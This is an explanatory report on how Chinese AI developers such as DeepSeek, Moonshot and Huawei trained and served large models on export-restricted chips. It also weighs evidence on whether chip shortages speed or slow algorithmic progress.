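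China's progress in packaging still relies heavily on imported machines. China can legally buy most of the machines that bond layers of silicon together, and it has bought them on a large scale. Its share of sales at the Dutch toolmaker Besi rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. Chinese toolmakers are catching up, and Naura introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026.

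The controls have had two opposite effects on Chinese chipmakers, although the argument about self-reliance often treats them as one policy. The limits on finished chips gave Huawei customers that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it. The limits on chipmaking machines and memory reduced what Huawei could make. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so additional demand does little for its output in the short run, although the revenue pays for later expansion. Without any controls, Huawei would have had a harder time winning customers, but it could have had its processors made at TSMC, as it did until 2020, and bought as much Korean memory as it could afford.

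## How did Chinese developers train strong models on restricted chips?

Chinese developers have made up for restricted chips mainly by cutting the arithmetic and memory that each token needs, and by scheduling the work so that chips seldom wait for one another. The best documented case is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 and trained on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. Only a few of DeepSeek's methods deal with those links, and most would save money on any chip. Later Chinese models apply similar methods to much longer texts. Chinese companies also serve large models on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the most detailed accounts of training one from scratch on Ascend come from Huawei itself.

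### Using a small part of a large model

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model: most of its layers contain many small blocks of parameters, called experts, instead of one large block. Each of these layers has 256 experts, and a routing step scores them for each token and picks the eight highest-scoring. One additional expert in each layer processes every token.

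DeepSeek-V3 needs far less arithmetic to train because it uses only some of its parameters on each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports that training takes 250 billion operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its parameters on every token, needs 2,448 billion, or 9.8 times as many. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the total training time as 2.788 million chip-hours for V3 and 30.84 million for Llama, a ratio of 11. The smaller number of active parameters therefore explains nearly all of the difference in training time, and DeepSeek's other methods mainly kept the chips from losing that advantage to idle time.

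One drawback of mixture-of-experts models is that some experts get too many tokens while the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty during training that pushes the router towards even use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score, lowering the adjustment after each training step if the expert was overloaded and raising it if the expert was underused. The adjustment affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get.

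The second drawback is that the design saves arithmetic but adds communication between chips, which makes it an awkward fit for the H800. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly had to travel to the chips that held their experts and back.

### A smaller memory and shorter numbers

To produce a new token, a model uses the earlier ones in a step called attention. It stores numbers for every earlier token in a KV cache to avoid recalculating them. V3 compresses these numbers into one short list and stores only that. Its cache takes up 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 was built for, the cache takes up 9 gigabytes instead of 66, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller cache lets the chip serve more users at once and read less data for each token.

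V3 also has a small extra module that predicts one token further ahead. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90 per cent of these predictions are right, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

DeepSeek did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit numbers. This doubles the chip's theoretical speed and halves the memory needed for whatever it stores in that form. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values, so the software has to scale each table of numbers to fit the range. One unusually large number stretches the scale, which makes many of the small ones round to zero. DeepSeek limited this rounding error by using a separate scale for each group of 128 values, or for each 128-by-128 block of the model's parameters.

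The H800 also adds up the products of 8-bit numbers with only about 14 bits of precision, which led to errors of up to nearly 2 per cent in DeepSeek's test on sums of 4,096 products. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running total to more precise units on the same chip after every 128 products. DeepSeek also kept the more sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the routing step, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

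### Working around the slow links

The H800's links to other chips in the same server carry 400 gigabytes a second in total, or 200 in each direction, and software can use about 160 of that 200. Traffic between servers goes through separate network cards at about 50 gigabytes a second per chip, and the controls did not slow those cards.

DeepSeek responded most directly to the slower links between its chips by avoiding tensor parallelism during training. This common method splits each large multiplication among several chips, which then have to exchange partial results in every layer, so it needs fast links to work well. Without it, each chip has to hold more data. DeepSeek made room by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them, and by moving a spare copy of the parameters to the server's ordinary memory.

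The traffic between experts was harder to avoid. In V3 it took about as long as the arithmetic, so a chip that did them in turn would have spent about half its time waiting. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe to do both at the same time. Training has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters. DualPipe pairs a piece of one batch's forward pass with a piece of another's backward pass, so that the chip calculates for one while it sends data for the other. It also feeds batches into the chain of chips from both ends, which reduces the time chips are idle.

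This approach uses extra memory because each chip holds two copies of its share of the parameters. It also leaves less of the chip for computation, since DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units to handle communication. Zhao and colleagues found that chips still spent about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step waiting because of gaps in the schedule.

DeepSeek also limited V3's router to sending each token to at most four servers. Without this limit, a token's eight experts could sit in eight different servers, and the token would have to cross the slow network eight times. V3 sends the token over the network once for each server, and faster links inside the server pass it to the right chips. Zhao and colleagues present this as a design for the H800, but it reduces traffic between servers, where the network is slow in H100 clusters as well.

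| Technique | Limit it eases | Specific to the H800? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic per token | No, and it adds traffic between chips |
| Compressed KV cache | Memory size and speed | No |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Arithmetic, memory and traffic | No |
| DualPipe | Waiting for data from other chips | Partly; it helps in any large cluster |
| At most four servers per token | Slow network between servers | Partly; H100 clusters have the same network |
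| No tensor parallelism | Reduced links inside the server | Yes |

Better scheduling gets more out of each chip, but the controls also limited the size of DeepSeek's cluster. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips but connected just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints".

### What the training run cost

DeepSeek reports that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. Pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of these. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million, which is the source of the widely repeated claim that V3 cost less than $6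 million.

The amount of arithmetic follows from a standard approximation. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations in the forward pass and four in the backward pass:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion operations per token gives a slightly higher total of 3.7 × 10^24 operations because it includes the arithmetic for attention.

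DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another, though some commentators have doubted them. Dividing 3.7 × 10^24 operations by 2.664 million chip-hours gives 386 trillion operations a second for each chip. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion, which is 39 per cent of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. That is a good but plausible result for a model of this kind. All of these figures come from DeepSeek, so their consistency does not prove the account.

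The $5.6 million is much less than the full cost of developing the model. According to DeepSeek's report, it excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, the algorithms and the data. No failure during the final run forced DeepSeek to go back to an earlier point, but the figure leaves out any failed attempts before that run, as well as the trials of 8-bit training. In one of these trials, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of V2 on roughly a trillion tokens, once with 8-bit numbers and once with 16-bit numbers. Assuming V2's 155 billion operations per token, the two runs together would have needed about 8 per cent as much arithmetic as training V3.

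During post-training, DeepSeek also distilled the abilities of one of its R1 reasoning models into V3. The 5,000 GPU-hours listed for that stage look far too few to include training the R1 model.

The $5.6 million also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the cluster. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million, and the network would add another $9 million, based on Zhao and colleagues' estimates. The $5.6 million covers only two months' rent of this equipment, at $2 per chip per hour. It is therefore roughly what someone who already had the finished design and the data would pay to rent the chips and train the model once.

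### DeepSeek-V4 and long texts

By 2026, developers wanted models that could process very long texts, such as a large code base or the record of an AI agent's work over many hours. Attention is the main obstacle because the model compares each new token with all earlier ones. A text ten times as long therefore needs about a hundred times as much attention arithmetic and a KV cache ten times as large.

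DeepSeek's V3.2, from 2025, used sparse attention, in which a first step that takes little compute scores the earlier tokens and the full calculation covers only the highest-scoring ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next generation, describes combining this with compression. Some layers merge the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one and then select the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge many more tokens at a time and use all of the merged entries. Both kinds keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because these usually matter most for predicting the next one.

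The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. At a context of one million tokens, it needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needs and 10 per cent of the KV cache. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, needs 10 per cent of the arithmetic and 7 per cent of the cache. If the cache limits the number of users, a chip could serve about ten times as many conversations of this length with V4-Pro as with V3.2. This saving is especially useful in China, where high-bandwidth memory is the scarcest part of the domestic chip supply.

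V4 also stores its experts in 4-bit numbers. On current chips this saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic. DeepSeek expects future hardware could do that arithmetic a third more efficiently.

DeepSeek used these efficiency gains for a larger model and longer texts, and total training compute rose. V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the same approximation as before gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times as much as V3.

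The V4 report also gives a simple rule for how fast the links need to be. DeepSeek now splits the experts into small groups, or waves, and starts calculating for one wave while the data for the next is still arriving. The chip never waits as long as

C / B ≤ 6,144 FLOP per byte

where C is the chip's arithmetic speed and B is the speed of its links. One gigabyte a second is therefore enough for about 6.1 trillion operations a second. By this rule, an H20 at its 8-bit peak of 296 trillion needs 48 gigabytes a second, roughly what a single network card can carry at best. An H800 at its own peak would need about 320, which is more than its links inside the server carry in either direction. Links are therefore a much smaller problem for the H20 than for the H800.

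V4 no longer limits each token to four servers. DeepSeek instead redesigned how it divides the work among chips to keep training efficient.

When a chip's arithmetic units, memory and communication links all run at full load, the chip can exceed its power limit and slow down, so DeepSeek asks chipmakers to leave more power headroom.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, handled long texts differently in Kimi K3, announced in July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports, based on the released model, that K3 has 104 billion active parameters and that 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention. These layers keep a fixed-size summary and update it with every token, so their memory use does not grow with the length of the text.

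The summary loses detail, so a model that relied on it alone would struggle to find one exact sentence in a long document. The other 24 layers therefore use full attention with a compressed cache, usually placed one after every three linear layers.

Moonshot first tried this pattern on a much smaller model, Kimi Linear, which had 48 billion parameters. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of that model. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar practice at DeepSeek, which tests each technique thoroughly on small models, makes a few adjustments at large scale and then commits to a single full run. A developer with few chips doesn't have enough computing power to test many designs at full size.

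K3 also limits the traffic that its extra experts create. Its predecessor, K2, sent each token to 8 experts as 7,168 numbers. K3 sends each token to 16 experts but first compresses it to 3,584 numbers, so the total per token stays at 57,344 numbers per layer. The technique came from Nvidia, according to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explainer on K3's technical report. Overall traffic still rises because K3 has about 50% more layers than K2.

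Moonshot says on its Kimi blog that these changes, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. The company gives the same figure for the gain in intelligence per unit of computing power in *Kimi K3开放日*, its statement for the release of the model's parameters, and says there that its supply of computing power is not plentiful.

K3's total cost is harder to work out than V3's because Moonshot has not disclosed the type or number of chips for the main training run, the number of tokens or the GPU-hours. The Chinese explainer guesses that the company has thousands of chips of the H100's generation but no large stock of Nvidia's newer rack-sized systems. Moonshot did publish a speed test of its linear-attention software on the H20, where it processed prompts 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast as an earlier version. This suggests that the H20 matters for serving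 the model, but it is little evidence of which chips Moonshot used for training.

### Serving models on Ascend chips

Running a finished model is much easier for Huawei's chips than training one, because running it involves no backward pass and one copy fits on a modest number of chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek served V3 and R1 on Nvidia hardware, using units of 32 H800s to read prompts. When generating answers, each chip produced an average of 1,850 tokens a second across all its users. If a unit fails, the operator loses some requests, which it can send elsewhere.

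Fast links matter for inference too, because each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts. Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3 could generate at most 67 tokens a second for each user on chips connected by ordinary network cards, even if the arithmetic took no extra time. With Nvidia's 72-chip rack, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. Huawei's systems, which link 384 chips, address the same bottleneck.

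Software has been a larger obstacle. An AI model runs on a chip through many small programs called kernels, each performing one kind of operation. DeepSeek wrote parts of V3's communication software in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips, and such code has to be rewritten for Ascend. For V4, DeepSeek wrote most of its special kernels in TileLang, a higher-level language that hides more of the chip's details. It also tested V4's method for overlapping communication and computation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The method made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives that lacked it. DeepSeek at first published only the Nvidia version.

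On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released support for Huawei's Ascend chips for TileLang and several of its own kernel libraries. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe this as a trade, since Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to prove its chips and DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs. They consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. In December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

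Shan and Patel found that Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in many versions, which differ in their number of working cores and their amount of memory and cache. Only a fraction of the processor dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. This lets it sell parts it would otherwise have to scrap, but developers may have to tune their software for several versions of the chip.

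AI models may reduce this work. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the company's kernel optimisation in the last stages of the model's development. In Moonshot's tests, K3 improved kernels on an Nvidia H200 and on a chip from another, unnamed vendor. If models can write good kernels for any chip, Nvidia's long lead in software will protect it less.

### Training on Ascend chips

Training a strong model takes thousands of chips working in step for weeks. A single faulty chip can stop the whole run, and runs that use more chips stop more often. Some faults corrupt the results without warning.

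*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. Its engineers reported three main difficulties: slow communication between chips, too little memory on each chip, and uneven use of the model's experts. At first, the chips achieved only 18.9 per cent of their peak speed.

The engineers raised this to 30 per cent. They separated the traffic inside servers from the traffic between them and overlapped both with arithmetic. To save memory, they recalculated some intermediate results and moved others temporarily to the server's main memory. They also predicted which experts would be busy and moved them between chips to even out the load. Before training, they had simulated about 10,000 designs to find one that suited the hardware. Ascend chips can do a lot of arithmetic relative to the speed of their links and memory, so wider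 layers, which do more arithmetic for each byte they move, did better in the simulation.

Huawei says that Pangu Ultra MoE performs about as well as DeepSeek-R1, so training a strong model on Ascend chips is possible, but it takes many more chips than training on H800s. Huawei trained the model at 1.46 million tokens a second, or about 240 per chip. DeepSeek processed about 1,540 per H800 when it trained V3, a model of similar size and design. At Huawei's rate, training V3 in the same two months would have taken about 13,000 Ascend chips instead of 2,048 H800s. The comparison is rough because the runs may have differed in details such as the length of the training texts. Huawei has also released better chips since then.

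Huawei changed the routing itself in another model, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). The model divides the experts into groups, one for each chip or set of chips, and sends every token to the same number of experts in each group, so no chip receives far more work than the others. This cut the imbalance between chips by more than half, and Huawei's software improvements raised the share of peak speed used in training by 35 per cent. The router can no longer always pick the eight best experts, a compromise similar to DeepSeek's limit of four servers.

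There is less evidence from outside Huawei, and it mostly concerns post-training. In June 2026, the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, adjusting all of its parameters, as James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training is harder than inference because the chips must also run the backward pass and hold the data it needs. But it can be a very small part of the work of training a model, and took 0.2 per cent of V3's GPU-hours. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote at the time that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were still struggling with training.

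The largest Chinese models were probably also trained mainly on Nvidia chips. *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (快科技, September 2026) noted reports of models with about a trillion parameters trained on Chinese chips, but found no confirmed case above two trillion. By then, the developers of the three largest released models, Baidu's Ernie 5.0, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, had not said that they trained on Chinese chips, though they would have had good reason to advertise it.

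DeepSeek may be the first leading independent developer to try a full training run on Huawei's Ascend chips. It plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main chip for training its next-generation model, V5, in 2027, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the report to the Chinese newspaper *STAR Market Daily*, which cited several industry sources. DeepSeek's new Ascend libraries make the plan more plausible, since many of the kernels that serve a model can also run the forward pass in training. DeepSeek would still need to do new work to run the backward pass and to keep thousands of uneven chips synchronized for weeks.

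## Does a shortage of chips speed up or slow down algorithmic progress?

A shortage of chips has probably changed what Chinese developers work on more than how fast their methods improve. It gives engineers a stronger reason to save compute but leaves them fewer chips for the experiments that lead to better methods. Until recently, many of these experiments needed so little compute that any large Chinese developer could run them. The compute they need is rising quickly, so the shortage will probably hold back Chinese research more in future than it has so far. Nobody has measured how fast Chinese methods would have improved without the controls, so all the evidence is indirect.

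### A reason to save compute, or too little to experiment with

Nine days after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January, the think tank Brookings argued in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress. On this view, companies with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them well, while DeepSeek's engineers had to find better methods because they could not solve a problem by adding more chips.

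Economists call this induced innovation. John Hicks, in *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of his 1932 book on wages, described a change in relative prices as "a spur to invention", particularly to inventions that save whatever has become expensive. He used the idea to explain why most inventions of the previous centuries saved labour, which had become relatively expensive because capital had grown faster than the workforce. The controls made compute expensive in China compared with engineers' time, so Chinese companies should put more engineers to work on saving compute. But this argument is about the kind of inventions people make and gives no reason to expect more of them in total, since an engineer who works on saving compute is not working on something else.

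Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, takes the opposite view. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Better methods make each chip more useful, but finding them takes experiments, and a developer with more chips can run more experiments. A lead in chips would then grow into a lead in methods. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

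Lin and Heim make a similar argument in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They add that if having less compute led to better methods, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. Such start-ups are usually also short of money, engineers and data, which weakens this argument. But Lin and Heim point out that DeepSeek had access to a cluster of 10,000 A100s from before the controls, which makes it a poor example of a company forced to work with very little.

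Gregory Allen questions whether the controls did much to change companies' incentives to save compute. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 think-tank report, he points out that every leading AI company, American or Chinese, was already trying to save compute and stood to make a lot of money from it. AI chips have been scarce worldwide since 2022, so American companies also have reason not to waste compute. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, was working hard on efficient computing before the controls existed. Allen adds that people who credit the controls with DeepSeek's success rarely ask how much further it would have got with more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans and had never been money.

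Allen is right that the controls did not create the incentive, but they could still have strengthened it. Hicks divided induced inventions into those that are profitable only at the new prices and those that would have been profitable at the old prices had anyone known about them. DeepSeek's ways around the H800's slow links are mostly of the first kind, since a company with H100s has less use for them. A smaller KV cache is of the second kind because it is useful on any chip, but a shortage could still have prompted someone to look for one. American interest in DeepSeek's methods therefore does not show whether the shortage led DeepSeek to develop them.

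### Gains that stay the same and gains that grow

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that an old method reaches some level of performance with compute C. If the gain is f(C), the new method reaches the same level with

C / f(C)

If the old method takes 10^24 FLOP and the gain is 4, the new one takes 2.5 × 10^23.

The gain can depend on the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, contrasts a method that halves the compute at every scale with one whose gain grows from 2 at 10^15 FLOP to 1,000 at 10^25. The middle row of this table assumes that the second gain grows at a steady rate:

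| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | New method, constant gain of 2 | New method, growing gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^14 (gain of 2) |
| 10^20 | 5 × 10^19 | 2.2 × 10^18 (gain of 45) |
| 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 10^22 (gain of 1,000) |

A developer who can only afford to test at 10^15 FLOP cannot tell these two methods apart.

Whether a gain grows depends on how quickly each method improves with compute. A model's loss has a floor that no amount of training can get below, and the part above the floor usually falls as a power of compute. If this part is A × C^(−a) for the old method and B × C^(−b) for the new one, setting the two equal gives

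f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

When a and b are equal, the gain does not depend on compute (C). When b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute, so developers with the most compute benefit most.

### What it costs to find a new method

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training innovations that are now standard. Each went into Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the models they were based on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and separately recorded the speed of the hardware.

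Many of the compute totals are small. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no training, because they made a calculation more efficient without changing its result. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. "ZeRO", which introduced a way of spreading training across many chips, tested it on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

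About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

Losing the other half would be serious, but no large Chinese developer is limited to eight chips. DeepSeek had more than 2,000 H800s for V3 alone. The growing amount of compute needed for experiments is a bigger concern. Excluding innovations that took almost no training, the compute used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s and about 10^24 FLOP, which is more than a quarter of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, those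 chips would need about a month. A company with a few thousand chips could run only a handful of such experiments a year if it also used the chips to train and serve its models.

China's supply of compute seems to be growing more slowly than this. Huawei's expected output, the suspect server trade and Nvidia's licensed sales would together increase China's 3 million H100-equivalents by about half in 2026, not counting any growth in rented chips. Developers can respond by using a larger share of their chips for research, but that leaves fewer to serve customers.

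Barnett's totals probably understate the compute needed for a discovery, because they are based on published successes and leave out failed experiments and later tests of whether a method still works in larger models. If one idea in ten works and failures use as much compute as successes, a discovery takes ten times the compute listed. The study also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of closed developers.

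The totals are also biased in the other direction, because researchers with more chips tend to use more, possibly more than they need. With fewer chips, they could run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

### Why small experiments can mislead

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute the main innovations save. They trained language models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, changing one component at a time. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the components they tested were 7.9 times as compute-efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, whereas multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7.

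They then compared LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The Transformer's gain was 7.9 at one level of performance and 29 at a better one, and they estimated it at about 77 for the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. The exponents in the formula above were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. The gain therefore grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

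The switch from LSTMs to Transformers also made extra compute more valuable. Ten times as much compute cuts the avoidable part of the loss by 19 per cent with Transformers, compared with 14 per cent with LSTMs, so the switch helped all developers but helped those with large clusters more.

The other big gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training text. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study found that developers should increase model size and training text equally. Gundlach and colleagues' formula for this change gives a gain of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. According to later research, Kaplan and colleagues, who worked in the United States, got the recommendation wrong partly because the models in their experiments were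 too small. A chip shortage could lead to the same kind of error by limiting the size of experiments.

The Transformer shows that small experiments can be enough to identify a better method. Its advantage over earlier methods also grows with scale, but it was already large in the models its inventors trained on eight chips. A shortage does the most harm when a new method's advantage appears only in very large training runs.

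Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues put the switch from LSTMs to Transformers at 352, the Chinchilla change at 3.7 and everything else at 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the paper compares them by their logarithms:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

The two changes that depend on scale therefore account for 88 per cent of the gains on this measure. For models trained with only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20.

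The 88 per cent depends on a very long extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips, and the largest used around a hundred-thousandth of the compute the results are applied to. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25 per cent in either direction would give a total gain anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation in an earlier version of the paper heroic, and notes that the size of the effect might change with scale.

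The smaller gains may also grow more than the paper assumes. It gives mixture-of-experts models a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites one study that estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10^20. The two studies disagree on the size of the gain, but both find that it increases with compute. If they are right about that, one of the methods that Chinese developers rely on most is worth even more to their American competitors, who have more compute.

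Using the earlier version's figures, Forethought estimates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7 if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Chinese training runs have still grown under the controls. DeepSeek used about three times as much compute for V4-Pro as for V3, so the controls have probably slowed Chinese developers' algorithmic progress by less than this estimate.

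### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data, which could be a good way for a developer with few chips to catch up. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest dataset gave a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, compared with 3.7 for the newest model design. Most of the data improvement came from collecting more web pages and filtering them better, and developers can test both on small models.

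These gains may shrink at larger scales. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, while a large one can learn from a much more mixed collection. Patel and Han also think the most valuable design changes were those that kept training runs on huge clusters stable and fast enough. Their small experiments could not measure this benefit, which matters most to developers with huge clusters.

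### Are Chinese developers more efficient?

If a shortage of chips made developers more efficient, Chinese models should get better results from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did not set out to test this, but their data allow a rough check. They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. They then estimated how much of each score came from four sources:

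log-odds of the score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect captures each company's own methods and data. Dividing an effect by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. The period effect for the last period, from mid-2024 to March 2025, was 0.692, so shared progress since the first period was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5.

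The same conversion gives each developer's efficiency relative to small, lesser-known developers. Among Chinese developers, it is 2.3 for DeepSeek, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen team and 23 for 01.AI. Among American developers, it is about 5 for Meta, 6 for Google, 10 for OpenAI and just over 60 for Microsoft and Nvidia. These figures show no sign that Chinese developers as a group were more efficient than American ones.

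DeepSeek's low position is uncertain. The margin of error is wide enough that DeepSeek could be no more efficient than the small developers. The result also changes with the sample. Among the larger models of major developers, DeepSeek is about level with Google and seven times as efficient as Meta. For mixture-of-experts models, compute estimates also depend heavily on which parameters are counted. Counting all of V3's parameters instead of only the active ones would overstate its training compute 18-fold.

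Mertens and colleagues also found that, among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a tenth as much computation as training Llama 3.1 405B. That difference is well within this variation, so one impressive model is weak evidence about the effect of the controls.

Compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance, and the compute behind the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold over the period. Methods mattered much more for less capable models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. This is consistent with China being able to reproduce last year's capabilities with much less compute but finding it hard to take the lead.

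The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and account for much of the progress since. Its compute figures for the largest closed models are outside estimates, but excluding those models did not change the main result.

### Why the studies disagree

Barnett's results suggest that a chip shortage does little harm to algorithmic progress, while those of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it could do a lot. But Barnett measured how much compute was used in the experiments that introduced a method, whereas Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much compute the method saves at each scale. A method can take little compute to discover and still benefit developers with the largest clusters most, as the Transformer did.

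The two studies also seem to conflict on small models, but they looked at different sizes and measured progress differently. Gundlach and colleagues found little progress in small models, at around 10^16 or 10^17 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues found the largest efficiency gains in small models, but theirs used more than 10^21 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues also used test scores, which improve with better data, fine-tuning and distillation, while Gundlach and colleagues kept the training data the same and measured only how well the models predicted text.

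The two sets of results may even support each other. Mertens and colleagues assume that a better method multiplies a developer's compute by the same factor at every scale. If some methods help more at larger scales, they attribute to compute some of the benefit that came from better methods. The 80 to 90 per cent would then partly reflect methods that work best in very large training runs, and a developer short of chips could not fully use those methods.

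### Did the controls change what Chinese researchers work on?

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes in Chinese activity around four American policy decisions: the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidises American chipmaking.

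Their first measure is how often programmers "forked" projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Forking a project means copying it into one's own account, usually to use or change it. Around these events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in China, or one additional copy of each project every seven weeks, and by 0.012 in the United States. The Chinese increase was largest around the controls that directly limited access to chips. The researchers also compared language-model projects with other software, to allow for general changes in programming activity.

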